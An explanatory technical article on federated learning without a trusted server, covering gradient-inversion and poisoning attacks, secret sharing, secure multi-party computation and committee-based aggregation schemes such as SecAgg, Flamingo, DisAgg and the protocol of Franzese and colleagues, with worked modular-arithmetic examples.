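# Peer-to-peer federated learning without a trusted server: aggregation by a committee of peers

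## Federated learning, its server, and the cryptography that can replace it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines everyone's changes, and the cycle repeats. This suits owners who cannot pool their records because privacy law forbids it or because they compete with each other, but they all have to trust whoever runs the server. Peer-to-peer federated learning removes the server. A small committee of participants can combine the changes instead, using cryptographic methods that let a group calculate with numbers none of its members can see.

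### One round of training

A model is a long list of *d* numbers, called parameters. Experiments in this field often use 100,000 or a million of them. Training goes in rounds. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the four steps of a round under federated averaging (FedAvg), the most widely used algorithm. First, the server sends the current model to some of the participants, or *peers*. Second, each of these peers takes several steps of gradient descent on its own data. In each step, it works out how the model's error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. Third, the peer sends its result back to the server. Fourth, the server averages the results, weighting each in proportion to how much data its peer has, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

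What comes back is, in effect, an *update*, a vector of *d* numbers that records how far local training moved each parameter. If peer *i* holds a fraction *p*ᵢ of all the data and its update is *u*ᵢ, the server turns the old model *w* into

*w*(new) = *w* + *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

where *n* is the number of peers. This combining step is the *aggregation*. In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each peer computes a single gradient on one batch of examples and sends that. Either way the process repeats many times: Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, put the usual number of rounds at a thousand or more, so a weakness in one round gives an attacker a thousand chances.

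### How an update gives away data

The server receives each peer's update separately and can analyze it. An update contains no raw records, but because the peer computed it from raw records, the server can sometimes reconstruct them.

The clearest case is a network whose first layer is fully connected with ReLU activation. Each neuron in that layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a training example *x* switches a neuron on, the gradient for that neuron's weights is *c* times *x* and the gradient for its bias is *c*, where *c* is the sensitivity of the error to that neuron. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives *x*. For an image with two pixels of values 0.2 and 0.9, and *c* equal to 0.5, the server would receive 0.1 and 0.45 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, and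 could recover both pixels exactly by division.

Batches make this harder because the gradients of all the examples that activate a neuron add up, so the division gives only a blend. The trick still works for any neuron that only one example activates. In 2021, a server had to tamper with the model to get many such neurons. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) altered the model's weights before sending it out so that many neurons would respond to only one example, and recovered more than half of a batch of 100 ImageNet images without any error. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, remove the need for tampering. They first recover the examples that are the only ones to activate some neuron, then subtract their contribution from every neuron, which leaves other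 neurons with only one example each. By repeating this, a server that only observes an honestly trained network recovers 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images, each with its correct label, from one round of FedSGD. Other attacks gather leakage over many rounds or extract text from the gradients of language models, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

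Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to deployed systems. The peeling attack needs that particular first layer and single-gradient updates. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested a more general method on current image classifiers and three object detectors. In this method, the server guesses the data, computes the update that the guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess until that update matches the one it received. Reconstruction looked improbable in modern configurations, even when the update came from one image. Their conclusion does not cover servers that tamper with the model or attackers who already have a good statistical picture of the data.

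The two results are compatible. Whether an update can be inverted depends on the model's architecture and the server's conduct, and in ordinary federated learning the peers control neither. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) point out in *GISKARD* that whoever operates the server also chooses the training objective, the architecture and the rule for combining updates. Uncertainty alone can also hinder a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator reviewed the pilot and concluded that the model weights might expose patient information through inversion attacks, and the project ended without an extension. The pilot used tabular data, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that, in this setting, a server that only observed completely recovered a batch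 of 64 records.

### Tampering and poisoning

A server can also falsify the result. It can leave out honest peers' updates, alter updates before averaging them, or give some peers far too much weight. Kasyap and colleagues add that it can side with malicious peers and favour their contributions. The other peers see only the finished model, and the basic protocol gives them no way to check that it is the average of what they sent.

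Peers can also harm the model. In *data poisoning*, a peer corrupts its own training examples, for instance by mislabelling them, and then trains normally. In *model poisoning*, it submits whatever update it chooses. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces a chosen wrong answer while the model behaves well on everything else. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) divides the field according to these two aims.

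A plain average has no resistance to model poisoning. Suppose one of 100 equally weighted peers wants to shift the model by a vector *v*. If the other 99 updates add up to *S*, the attacker submits 100*v* − *S*, and the average is exactly *v*. Late in training the honest updates nearly cancel, so *S* is close to zero and the attacker does not need to know it. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) calls this model replacement.

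An update 100 times the normal size would be easy to spot, so better attacks stay within the normal range. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists several. One keeps every coordinate at a plausible value but still shifts the average, while others stay close enough to the honest updates to pass filters that measure distance. *XFED* (2026) simulated attackers who do not coordinate, in a network of 10,000 peers of whom 1% took part in each round. The damage grew as the malicious share rose from 1% towards 30%, and the model ended up nearly unusable. Such figures should be read with caution, because simulations tend to overstate the harm that attacks do. Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation by Shejwalkar and colleagues in which several well-known poisoning attacks did much less harm under realistic training conditions.

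### Kinds of bad behaviour, and what a replacement must achieve

Cryptographers classify misbehaving parties by what they are willing to do. A *semi-honest* (or "honest-but-curious") party follows the protocol but keeps everything it receives and tries to learn from it. A *malicious* (or Byzantine) party may do anything, including sending different messages to different parties or going silent at a bad moment. A server that only inverts gradients is semi-honest, while one that rewrites the model first is malicious. Parties *collude* when they pool what they know or plan their actions together. Security proofs usually assume the worst case, in which one adversary controls all the corrupt parties, *f* of the *n* peers, and sees everything they see.

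Franzese and colleagues state three properties that a system without a trusted server should guarantee against such an adversary. *Confidentiality* means that nobody learns more about another peer's update than the final result implies. *Correctness* means that the published result is the agreed function of the updates that the peers submitted. *Robustness* means that training still produces an accurate model when some of those updates are poisoned. A system can be correct without being robust, because correctly averaging poisoned updates can still produce an inaccurate model.

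Confidentiality and robustness conflict. Robust aggregation rules replace the plain average with something harder to skew. They work by comparing individual updates, and Touat and colleagues stress that privacy mechanisms exist to prevent that inspection. A trusted server resolves the conflict because it can inspect every update and keep them all confidential. Without one, the peers need a way to compute on updates that stay hidden.

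### Splitting a number into shares

The basic tool is a scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits a secret number into *shares* so that anyone holding a chosen threshold of them can recover the number, while fewer shares reveal nothing about it.

Suppose one peer has the secret 7, another has the secret 5, and three committee members are to find the sum. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101, so 100 + 5 gives 4. The first peer picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line 7 + 3*x*. It gives the first, second and third members the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 respectively, as their shares. The other peer picks 4 and does the same with 5 + 4*x*. Each member then adds its two shares.

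| | Member 1 (*x* = 1) | Member 2 (*x* = 2) | Member 3 (*x* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7, from 7 + 3*x* | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Shares of 5, from 5 + 4*x* | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Sum of the two shares | 19 | 26 | 33 |

The sums lie on the line 12 + 7*x*, because adding two lines gives another line. The members can find this line from any two of its points. The sums at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 are 19 and 26, so the line rises by 7 at each step, and its value at *x* = 0 is 19 − 7 = 12, which is the sum of the secrets.

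No member learns 7 or 5 during the process. Member 1 holds the share 10, which fits the secret 7 with slope 3, but also fits the secret 50 with slope 61 (50 + 61 = 111, which leaves 10). For each of the 101 possible secrets, exactly one slope gives 10, and the peer chose its slope at random, so member 1 learns nothing about the secret from its share. More computing power would not help, though the channels that carry the shares still rely on ordinary encryption. However, the peer who contributed 7 can subtract it from the result, 12, to find the other's 5, and no protocol could prevent this with only two contributors. With hundreds of peers, the sum reveals far less about any one of them, and differential privacy, which adds noise to the result, can bound what it still reveals.

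Two members who collude can recover both secrets. To withstand larger coalitions, the peer uses a polynomial of higher degree, with random terms up to *x* to the power *t*. Any *t* + 1 shares then recover the secret, while any *t* shares reveal nothing about it. A line is the case *t* = 1.

Real updates consist of fractions, some of them negative, so each peer first rounds its numbers to integers modulo a large prime. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rounding barely reduces model quality if the prime is large enough, and that the standard choice is 2³² or more. In the simplest version, the peer then shares each of the *d* numbers separately.

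### Why addition is free and multiplication is not

In the example, the members exchanged no messages until they revealed the sum. Any number of additions can be done this way, as can multiplication by a publicly known constant, so a committee can compute a weighted average of a thousand updates with each member working only on its own shares.

Multiplying two secrets increases the number of shares needed to recover the result. If each member multiplies its shares of 7 and 5, the three members get 90, 68 and 70 after reduction modulo 101. These are points on (7 + 3*x*)(5 + 4*x*) = 35 + 43*x* + 12*x*², whose value at zero is the product, 35. This curve is a parabola, so two points are not enough to determine it. If members 1 and 2 treated their shares as points on a line, they would get 11. All three members must now contribute, and after one more multiplication by a shared secret, three would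 be too few.

Multiplying two shared values generally doubles the degree of the underlying polynomial from *t* to 2*t*, so recovering the result takes 2*t* + 1 shares instead of *t* + 1. The *t* corrupt members may withhold their shares or send false ones, so the honest members must supply all 2*t* + 1. Multiplication therefore requires a considerably larger committee. Franzese and colleagues used 46 members for two aggregation rules that only add shares and 121 for one that multiplies them.

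After a multiplication, the members have to bring the polynomial's degree back down to *t* before they can continue. The classic method is a 1988 protocol by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, known as BGW, which *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes in full. Each member deals out shares of a random polynomial of degree 2*t* whose value at zero is 0. Adding these to the product hides its other terms and leaves the secret unchanged. The members then cut off all terms above degree *t*. They can do this without knowing the polynomial, because the cut is a linear operation on the shares, made up of sums and fixed public multipliers that they can already compute in secret. Each layer of multiplications requires a round of messages between every pair of members. Sorting and comparing numbers takes many multiplications, so robust rules such as the median need a lot of communication when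 run on shares.

### Catching cheats

Shamir's scheme on its own assumes that everyone is semi-honest. A malicious peer could hand out the shares 10, 13 and 20 instead of 10, 13 and 16. Members 1 and 2 would then recover 7, members 1 and 3 would recover 5, and members 2 and 3 would recover 100. The shares would no longer determine a single secret, so the peer could spoil the result.

*Verifiable secret sharing* (VSS) is secret sharing in which the holders can detect such inconsistent pieces. In the BGW version, the peer hides its secret in a polynomial in two variables, which works like a grid of numbers, and gives each member one row and one column. Member 1's row crosses member 2's column at a single cell, so the two can compare that cell without showing each other anything new. If the values differ, a member complains publicly and the peer has to reveal the disputed number. If more than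 *t* members demand that the peer publish all the data it gave them, the peer must be cheating, and the committee replaces its secret with zero. These disclosures don't expose an honest peer's secret, because only corrupt members would raise a false complaint and they already hold the disputed numbers. A member can also lie later, when the committee puts the shares back together, but error-correcting codes still recover the right value if enough honest shares are present.

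Consistent shares can still encode a forbidden value, such as an update 100 times too large. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a party convince others that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. A peer can use one to show that every entry of its update is 0 or 1 without revealing which entries are which. Parties can also prove that each message they send is the one the protocol prescribes given their private data, without revealing that data. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* credits this idea with turning protocols for semi-honest parties into protocols that withstand malicious ones.

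*Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) protocols let several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only its output. Their security is defined by comparison with an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy helper who receives every input in private, computes the function and announces the output. A protocol is secure if any attack that works against it would also work against the helper. BGW meets this standard by breaking the function into additions and multiplications and performing them in sequence on shares. MPC provides confidentiality and correctness, but even the helper would accept a false input, so robustness to false inputs depends on the choice of function.

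### The committee

With these tools, a group of peers can do the server's job. In the design of Franzese and colleagues, the peers randomly choose *m* of themselves to form an *aggregation committee*. Every peer trains on its own data, splits its update into *m* shares with VSS, sends one share to each committee member, and proves in zero knowledge that the update has the right form. The members run an MPC protocol on the shares to compute the agreed aggregation rule, then send the result to all the peers, who accept the version that most members report. As long as the number of corrupt members does not exceed the protocol's *corruption threshold* *t*, no member can see an individual update, or drop or change one without the others noticing. The peers cannot tell which of them are corrupt, so the committee must be large enough that a random draw will almost never include more than *t* corrupt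 members.

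## How a peer committee differs from other ways of removing trust in the server

Several kinds of system offer training without a trusted server. Many of them include a group of peers called a committee, but the presence of a committee says little about how much power the server has lost. Four questions distinguish the systems better. The first is who picks the parties that do the aggregation, since whoever does could choose accomplices. The second is who carries the messages, since a carrier can drop them, and can swap encryption keys if nobody checks. The third is which parties could read a peer's update if they pooled everything they hold. The fourth is who learns the result, since a party that alone receives it can pass on a different one.

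In the design of Franzese and colleagues, the peers draw the committee at random and send it their shares directly. Committee members can read an update only if more than *t* of them collude, and every peer receives the result. The alternatives give up at least one of these properties, usually to reduce overhead or to tolerate unreliable devices.

### One server and cancelling masks

The best-known approach keeps the server and hides the individual updates from it. Bonawitz and colleagues published SecAgg in 2017, and Mehmood and colleagues call it the first practical protocol of this kind. Every pair of peers agrees on a random number, a *mask*, for each parameter. One peer adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel out in the total.

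Suppose peers A, B and C hold 7, 5 and 4, again modulo 101. A and B agree on the mask 20, A and C on 33, and B and C on 50. A sends 7 + 20 + 33 = 60. B sends 5 − 20 + 50 = 35. C sends 4 − 33 − 50, which is 22 modulo 101. Each message looks random to the server, but the three add up to 117, which is 16 modulo 101, the correct sum.

If C's phone loses its connection before sending anything, the server holds 60 + 35 = 95, which still includes C's pairwise masks, 33 and 50. The peers therefore give each other secret shares of their mask keys in advance, so that those still connected can help the server remove these masks. But if C's message, 22, is only late and arrives after the server has learned the masks, the server can add 83 and recover C's number, 4. To prevent this, each peer adds a second, personal mask. For each peer, the server may ask for the personal mask if the peer reported or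 the pairwise masks if it dropped out, but never for both.

A malicious server can get both kinds of mask by telling some peers that C has dropped out and others that C is online, then collecting one kind from each group (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023, *Flamingo*). A 2020 protocol by Bell and colleagues prevents this by having the peers compare what the server told them, but it still leaks more than one total. In an example from Ma and colleagues, with 5,000 peers of whom a fifth drop out and a fifth are corrupt, a malicious server can learn separate sums for two subsets. The protocol also needs either a server that follows the protocol while the peers exchange keys or a *public key infrastructure* (PKI), a trusted directory that shows which encryption key belongs to whom.

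Masking therefore protects the updates fairly well, but the server still relays every message and computes the result alone, and the peers train next on whatever model it sends them.

### Two servers that must not collude

Another approach divides the server's work between two servers. Each peer cuts its update into two random-looking pieces that add up to the update and sends one to each server, so neither server can read anything alone. *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) extends this to servers that cheat. Every shared value comes with an authentication tag, equal to the value multiplied by a secret key that neither server holds in full. A server that changes its piece cannot change the tag to match, so the honest server notices and stops. AlphaFL withstands one malicious server, even one that colludes with malicious peers. When servers and peers do not collude, it takes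 25–79% longer to run than Elsa, an earlier two-server system that protects the updates but does not guarantee a correct result. The design cannot withstand two corrupt servers, and the paper leaves that case aside.

In most two-server systems, both servers have to handle data in proportion to the size of the model. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) gives nearly all of that work to one server. Each peer expands a short random seed into a mask as long as its update, sends the masked update to the heavy server, and sends only the seed to the light one. Apart from a little noise, the sum of the masks equals the mask generated from the sum of the seeds. The light server therefore adds up the seeds and sends the total to the heavy server, which can then unmask the sum of the updates but no single update. With 262,144 parameters, TAPAS ran 93 times faster than Prio, the standard two-server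 system, and 17.5 times faster than Elsa. Its strongest version also produces evidence of which party cheated, whereas in Elsa an honest server whose check fails cannot tell whether a peer or the other server was malicious.

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou argue that a lightweight second server makes the promise not to collude more credible. The argument has some merit, because a laptop can do the second server's work, so many more organisations could run it. However, no cryptographic test can show the peers that the two companies running the servers are not exchanging files, and the same two servers stay in place for every round. A group of competing banks would also have to agree on who runs them.

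Some systems go further and run the whole training process on several servers that hold shares of the data. *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) objects that this turns federated learning into outsourced computation.

### Gossip between neighbours

Gossip learning has no aggregator. Each peer trains a model, exchanges models with a few neighbours, averages the models it receives with its own, and trains again. Over many exchanges, information from every peer spreads through the network. Attackers have no server to target, and the peers don't have to organise a committee.

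In the basic form, however, each neighbour receives a peer's model in the clear, so it can try the same reconstruction attacks as a server. Doubts about the safety of this arrangement go back at least to *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022). A peer can also learn the private value of a peer it has never contacted. Suppose A, B and C hold 3, 5 and 10, and A and C each talk only to B. B first sends A its own value, 5, then averages all three numbers and sends A the result, 6. A multiplies 6 by 3 and subtracts its own 3 and B's 5, which leaves C's value, 10.

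Real training is more complicated, because every peer adds a new gradient at every step. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) still found that a single attacker can often reconstruct the data of many other peers, including some that are many hops away in the network.

### Every peer computes

The peers can avoid both a server and exposed updates by all taking part in one MPC protocol. *Brave* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a trimmed mean, in which the peers discard the *f* largest and *f* smallest values of each parameter and average the rest. Each peer first publishes a *commitment* to its model, which hides the model but prevents the peer from changing it later. The peers then compare their hidden values pair by pair, agree on the ranking, trim it, and add up the remaining values under masks that cancel in the sum. The guarantee holds if there are more than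 3*f* + 2 peers, so ten peers can tolerate two corrupt ones. In a test with ten peers, two attackers reversed the sign of their models. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 11% under plain averaging but stayed at 97% with Brave.

The comparison step seems to reveal the differences between peers' values as well as their ranking. To let a third peer compare the values of P and Q, the protocol adds the same secret number to both and sends it the results. If the values are 7 and 5 and the secret number is 40, the third peer receives 47 and 45, so it learns which value is larger and that they differ by 2. Once the round publishes the sum of the values that survived trimming, anyone who knows all the differences can work out each of those values. This follows from the published equations. Xu and colleagues prove their system private, but their definition of privacy covers only what an observer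 can learn from one peer's own messages, and this leak comes from combining the messages of two peers.

SecureDL, the system in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness* (2024), also uses MPC to protect decentralised learning. It checks the direction of each update and scales all updates to the same length, so no peer can gain influence by sending a huge one.

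The main obstacle to involving every peer is the amount of computation. In Brave, each peer checks every pair of other peers on every parameter. With 1,000 peers and a million parameters, that would mean about 500 billion comparisons per peer in each round. The experiments used 10 to 20 peers.

### Ledgers

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly and can add to but not rewrite. A *smart contract* is a program stored on the blockchain that all of those computers run in the same way. Together they can replace the server in choosing who does what and in keeping a history that nobody can secretly alter, but they don't hide updates. In one scheme that Franzese and colleagues describe, participants upload their locally trained models to the chain, where signatures prove who sent them, and a single leader runs each round.

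Swarm Learning has the same gap. Participants enrol through a smart contract and can join or leave at any time. Smart contracts also elect a new peer to act as server for each round, so no party holds the position permanently. But the elected peer averages readable models, so over a thousand rounds many different peers read them. Swarm Learning also has no defence against poisoning.

Biscotti is much closer to a peer committee. One committee selects updates with Multi-Krum, a rule that favours updates close to many others, and a second committee uses Shamir shares to add up the selected updates. According to Franzese and colleagues, Biscotti is secure only against semi-honest parties and works with no robust rule other than Multi-Krum. Xu and colleagues add that it relies on differential privacy, whose noise may make the model less accurate.

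### A committee and no server

A committee needs no ledger if the peers can choose it themselves. In *Two-Phase Multi-Party Computation Enabled Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Kanagavelu, Li and colleagues, 2020), every peer submitted a short list of random votes. The peers added the lists under MPC, and the totals determined the committee members. They held this election once for the whole of training. In each round, every peer split its model into three shares, one for each of three committee members. The members added the shares they held, exchanged the totals, and sent the averaged model to every peer.

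The saving comes from sending fewer messages. If all *n* peers exchange shares and then totals with each other, a round takes 2*n*(*n* − 1) messages, or 32,512 for 128 peers. With a three-member committee, it takes a little over 500. At that size, Kanagavelu and colleagues measured a 25-fold speedup over all-peer MPC, which took 390 seconds, though their model had only 242 parameters and all the peers ran on one machine.

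The protection is weak because the three members together can rebuild any peer's model, and they serve until training ends. Each peer also receives the result from just one member, so a malicious member could send a false model to a third of the peers. Franzese and colleagues designed their much larger committees to withstand malicious members. GISKARD, the 2026 system of Touat and colleagues, also uses no server and spreads the work over a tree of peers.

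### Committees that help a server

Most recent work on committees keeps the server because phones go offline without warning, and a server that is always available can collect their messages and forward them later.

In Flamingo, peers send their masked updates to the server once and can then leave. They also attach the seeds of their masks, encrypted so that only a small committee of *decryptors*, acting together, can open them. A random seed from a public source, such as Cloudflare's, determines the decryptors. Before opening anything, the decryptors exchange signed lists of which peers dropped out. If the server gave them conflicting lists, it gets nothing. All these messages pass through the server, which may be malicious, but blocking them only prevents it from getting the result. Corrupt and absent decryptors together must make up less than a third of the committee. Ma and colleagues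 used Flamingo to train a network on an extended set of handwritten characters in about 40 minutes, compared with roughly three and a half hours for the protocol by Bell and colleagues.

Flamingo fixes in advance which peers should contribute to a round. That is awkward if phones check in whenever they are idle. At ten per second, gathering 10,000 phones takes over a quarter of an hour, and the first may have left before the last arrive. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) lets each peer send one encrypted message at any time. The server adds up the encrypted messages, and the decryptors then help it decrypt only the total. A majority of the decryptors must be honest, but *Willow* sets no rule for choosing them, so whoever deploys the system must decide how to do so. A malicious server can leave honest peers out of the sum.

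The decryptors in Flamingo still process more data as the number of peers grows. *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the committee's work and its traffic with the server constant, regardless of the number of peers or the size of the model. With 1,024 peers, the server sends the committee over 100 times less data than in Flamingo and Willow, and the committee sends back over 300 times less.

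These three committees add little overhead because they handle only keys and never hold the updates, not even as shares. This also means they cannot compare updates or apply a robust aggregation rule to them. They help the server compute a sum that only the server learns.

The committees in NOMAI compute the gradients themselves, under MPC, from shares of the training data that peers give them. A public source of randomness sorts the peers into many separate committees, each responsible for part of the data. The server sends each committee shares of the current model and receives only the combined gradient at the end, so the peers never see the model's weights. In all the other systems here, peers need the model in order to train it. Sun and colleagues know of only one earlier single-server system that also hides the weights, POSEIDON, which relies on much slower encrypted computation.

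Hiding the model could let the server send different weights to different committees, which can expose a chosen peer's gradient even when the server sees only sums. In the version of NOMAI for malicious parties, the committees therefore check that their shares encode the same model before they begin. That version needs less than 700 milliseconds of computation per peer for one step of training on handwritten digits, and the system can support over a million peers. However, the network in that test had only about 500 parameters, and the largest one that Sun and colleagues list had about a million. Secret weights suit a company that regards its model as intellectual property, but not hospitals or banks that train a model together in order to use it.

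The table compares the systems, including DisAgg, which is the hardest to classify. Except in NOMAI, a server that learns the result also sends the peers their next model.

| System | Who picks the aggregators? | Who carries the messages? | Who could read an update? | Who learns the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | Nobody; the server aggregates | The server | The server, with enough colluding peers or by lying about dropouts | The server |
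| AlphaFL, TAPAS | The organisers, in advance | Peers contact both servers | Both servers together | The servers, then the peers |
| Gossip | Nobody; each peer averages | Peers | Each neighbour, and often distant peers | Every peer, in its own version |
| Brave | Nobody; all peers take part | Peers | Apparently any other peer | Every peer |
| Swarm Learning | A smart contract | Peers and the ledger | The peer elected for the round | Every peer |
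| Biscotti | A rule run on the ledger | Peers and the ledger | Colluding committee members | Every peer |
| Flamingo | A public random seed | The server | The server with over a third of the decryptors | The server |
| Willow | Left open | The server | The server with at least half of the decryptors | The server |
| NOMAI | A public random seed | The server | More than *t* members of one committee, who hold the peer's data | The server |
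| DisAgg | The server | The server | More than *t* members | The server |
| Two-phase MPC | All peers, by vote | Peers | All three members together | Every peer |
| Franzese and colleagues | All peers, by random draw | Peers | More than *t* members | Every peer |

### DisAgg, a committee that the server appoints

DisAgg uses the same kind of arithmetic as the serverless committees. Its committee members, called Aggregators, receive Shamir-style shares of the updates themselves and add them up. But a server coordinates the protocol, as in Flamingo and Willow.

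A round begins when the server invites randomly chosen peers and collects their public keys. It picks some of these peers as Aggregators and sends their keys to the rest. Each remaining peer trains the model, splits its update into shares, encrypts each share for one Aggregator and sends them all to the server, which forwards them. Each Aggregator decrypts its shares, adds them up and returns the total, and the server reconstructs the summed update from these totals. The Aggregators contribute no updates in that round.

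Mehmood and colleagues assume that the server is semi-honest, meaning that it may collude with some peers but picks the Aggregators at random. They size the committee so that a random draw has a chance of less than 2⁻⁴⁰ of including too many corrupt members. This bound doesn't hold if the server chooses the members deliberately. With 100,000 peers, a tenth of them corrupt, the server could fill all 830 seats in their largest experiment with corrupt peers and read every update. If it could also register fake peers, it could fill the seats with those instead, without corrupting any real ones.

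To address this problem when the server may be malicious, Mehmood and colleagues require a shared random seed from a trusted source, as in Flamingo. The seed stops the server from choosing the members, but the server could still attack in two other ways. It delivers the Aggregators' public keys, so it could substitute its own and decrypt every share as it passes through. Flamingo and NOMAI assume a PKI, which prevents this. The server also decides whose shares to forward, so it could forward those of one honest peer along with those of many fake ones, then subtract the fake updates, which it knows, from the total. None of these attacks breaks DisAgg on its own terms, since a semi-honest server would not attempt them, but they show how much of its security depends on that assumption.

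Running DisAgg with a committee and no server would require no new mathematics. The peers would have to draw the committee members themselves and get the members' keys from a source they trust. The members would then have to exchange their totals and send the result to everyone. Kanagavelu and colleagues had a small committee do this kind of summing in 2020, so it is hard to accept Mehmood and colleagues' claim that DisAgg is the first protocol to apply committee-based summation directly to model aggregation.

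DisAgg's advantage is speed at a scale that no serverless committee described here has reached. Mehmood and colleagues compared it with OPA, the fastest earlier protocol of its type, whose committee handles only keys. With 100,000 peers and 100,000 parameters, a round took 65 seconds with DisAgg and 298 with OPA. They measured computing time on a single machine and estimated communication time from typical 5G speeds. Most of the reduction came from the server's computation, which fell from 211 seconds to 9 because the server no longer had to unmask anything. The Aggregators' own computing time rose from 0.2 seconds to 19, which offset part of this reduction.

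The Aggregators' downloads grow as well. With a million peers and a million parameters, each Aggregator, possibly a phone, would download over 12 gigabytes per round at the committee size that gives the shortest round, compared with about 32 megabytes in OPA. A larger committee cuts this to about 269 megabytes, because each polynomial can then carry more parameters and every share becomes smaller. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that DisAgg would still be three times as fast as OPA.

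## One training round with a committee, step by step

A committee that replaces the server must reject malformed updates without being able to read them, and compute a result that its corrupt members cannot falsify. The 2023 protocol of Franzese and colleagues does both in a single training round.

### Splitting the aggregation rule into three functions

The protocol can use many aggregation rules, as long as each rule splits into three functions. F^C, the local training, takes a peer's data, the current model and whatever the peer has stored from earlier rounds, and returns an update *u*. F^P, the preprocessing, converts *u* into a standard form *v*. F^R, the aggregation, combines every peer's *v* into the change to the shared model.

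With a trusted server, the peers compute F^C and the server computes F^P and F^R. Each operation takes much more work when a committee computes on shares, so Franzese and colleagues have the peers compute F^P and leave only F^R to the committee. A malicious peer can then fake its preprocessing. Peers could be required to prove in zero knowledge that they preprocessed correctly, but such proofs are slow. For suitable rules, the committee only has to check that *v* has a permitted form. Every permitted *v* could have come from some update, a property that Franzese and colleagues call *computational surjectivity*. A peer that invents a *v* therefore gains no more than it would by inventing an update, which a robust rule must withstand anyway.

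Their lightest rule, robust stochastic aggregation (RSA), turns *v* into a list of votes. Each peer trains its own copy of the model and compares it with the shared one. For every parameter, it votes 1 if its own value is higher and 0 if it is lower. F^R counts the votes. If *s* is the number of votes to raise a parameter minus the number to lower it, the new value is

*w*(new) = *w* + *ηλs* − *η*∇*f*₀(*w*)

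where *η* is a step size that shrinks as training goes on, *λ* sets the weight of the votes, and *f*₀ is a public penalty term that involves nobody's data. The committee only has to find *s*, and each peer can work out the rest for itself.

### Drawing, training and sharing

Suppose five peers, A to E, train a model with a single parameter, and at most one of them is corrupt. They first choose the committee by a joint coin flip, which nobody can bias as long as one peer is honest. This stops anyone from packing the committee with accomplices, as a malicious server could in DisAgg. The flip selects A, B, D and E as members 1 to 4, and a committee of this size can tolerate one corrupt member.

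Next, all five peers train (F^C). No cryptography protects this step, so nobody else can tell if a peer trains on mislabelled data or does not train at all.

The peers then turn their results into votes (F^P), which are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. A peer can lie at this step too, but it can't use a vote to submit the oversized update that model replacement requires.

Each peer now splits its vote into four shares with verifiable secret sharing and sends one to each committee member. As before, all arithmetic is modulo 101, and a share is a point on a line whose value at zero is the secret. The slopes would normally be random numbers up to 100, but this example uses small ones to keep the sums readable.

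| | Vote | Slope | Member 1 (A) | Member 2 (B) | Member 3 (D) | Member 4 (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 25 | 33 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| E | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Total | 3 | 24 | 27 | 51 | 75 | 99 |

Each member sees only its own column and cannot work out anyone else's vote from it. The cross-checks between members expose a peer whose shares do not lie on one line. Once the votes are shared, the honest members' shares determine each line, so E cannot change its vote after learning the result, and no member can change it for E.

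### Checking votes that nobody can read

Shares can be consistent without encoding a valid vote. If C shared 5 instead of 0, the total would be 8 and the net vote 2×8 − 5 = 11, which would look suspicious with only five voters. But if C shared −2, the total would be 1 and the net vote −3, which would reverse the outcome and still look ordinary.

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) addresses this problem for counts, such as how many phones have a sensitive app installed, where one phone can ruin the total by submitting a large random number. It tests whether *x*(1 − *x*) = 0 for each shared number *x*. The product is 0×1 = 0 for a vote of 0 and 1×0 = 0 for a vote of 1. A peer who shares 5 produces 5×(−4) = −20, or 81 modulo 101, and a peer who shares −2 produces −2×3 = −6. The members open only this product, which is zero for every honest peer and so doesn't reveal the peer's vote.

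The modulus has to be prime so that a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, which leaves 0 and 1 as the only numbers that pass. Modulo 6, for instance, 3×(−2) = −6 counts as zero, so 3 would also pass as a vote.

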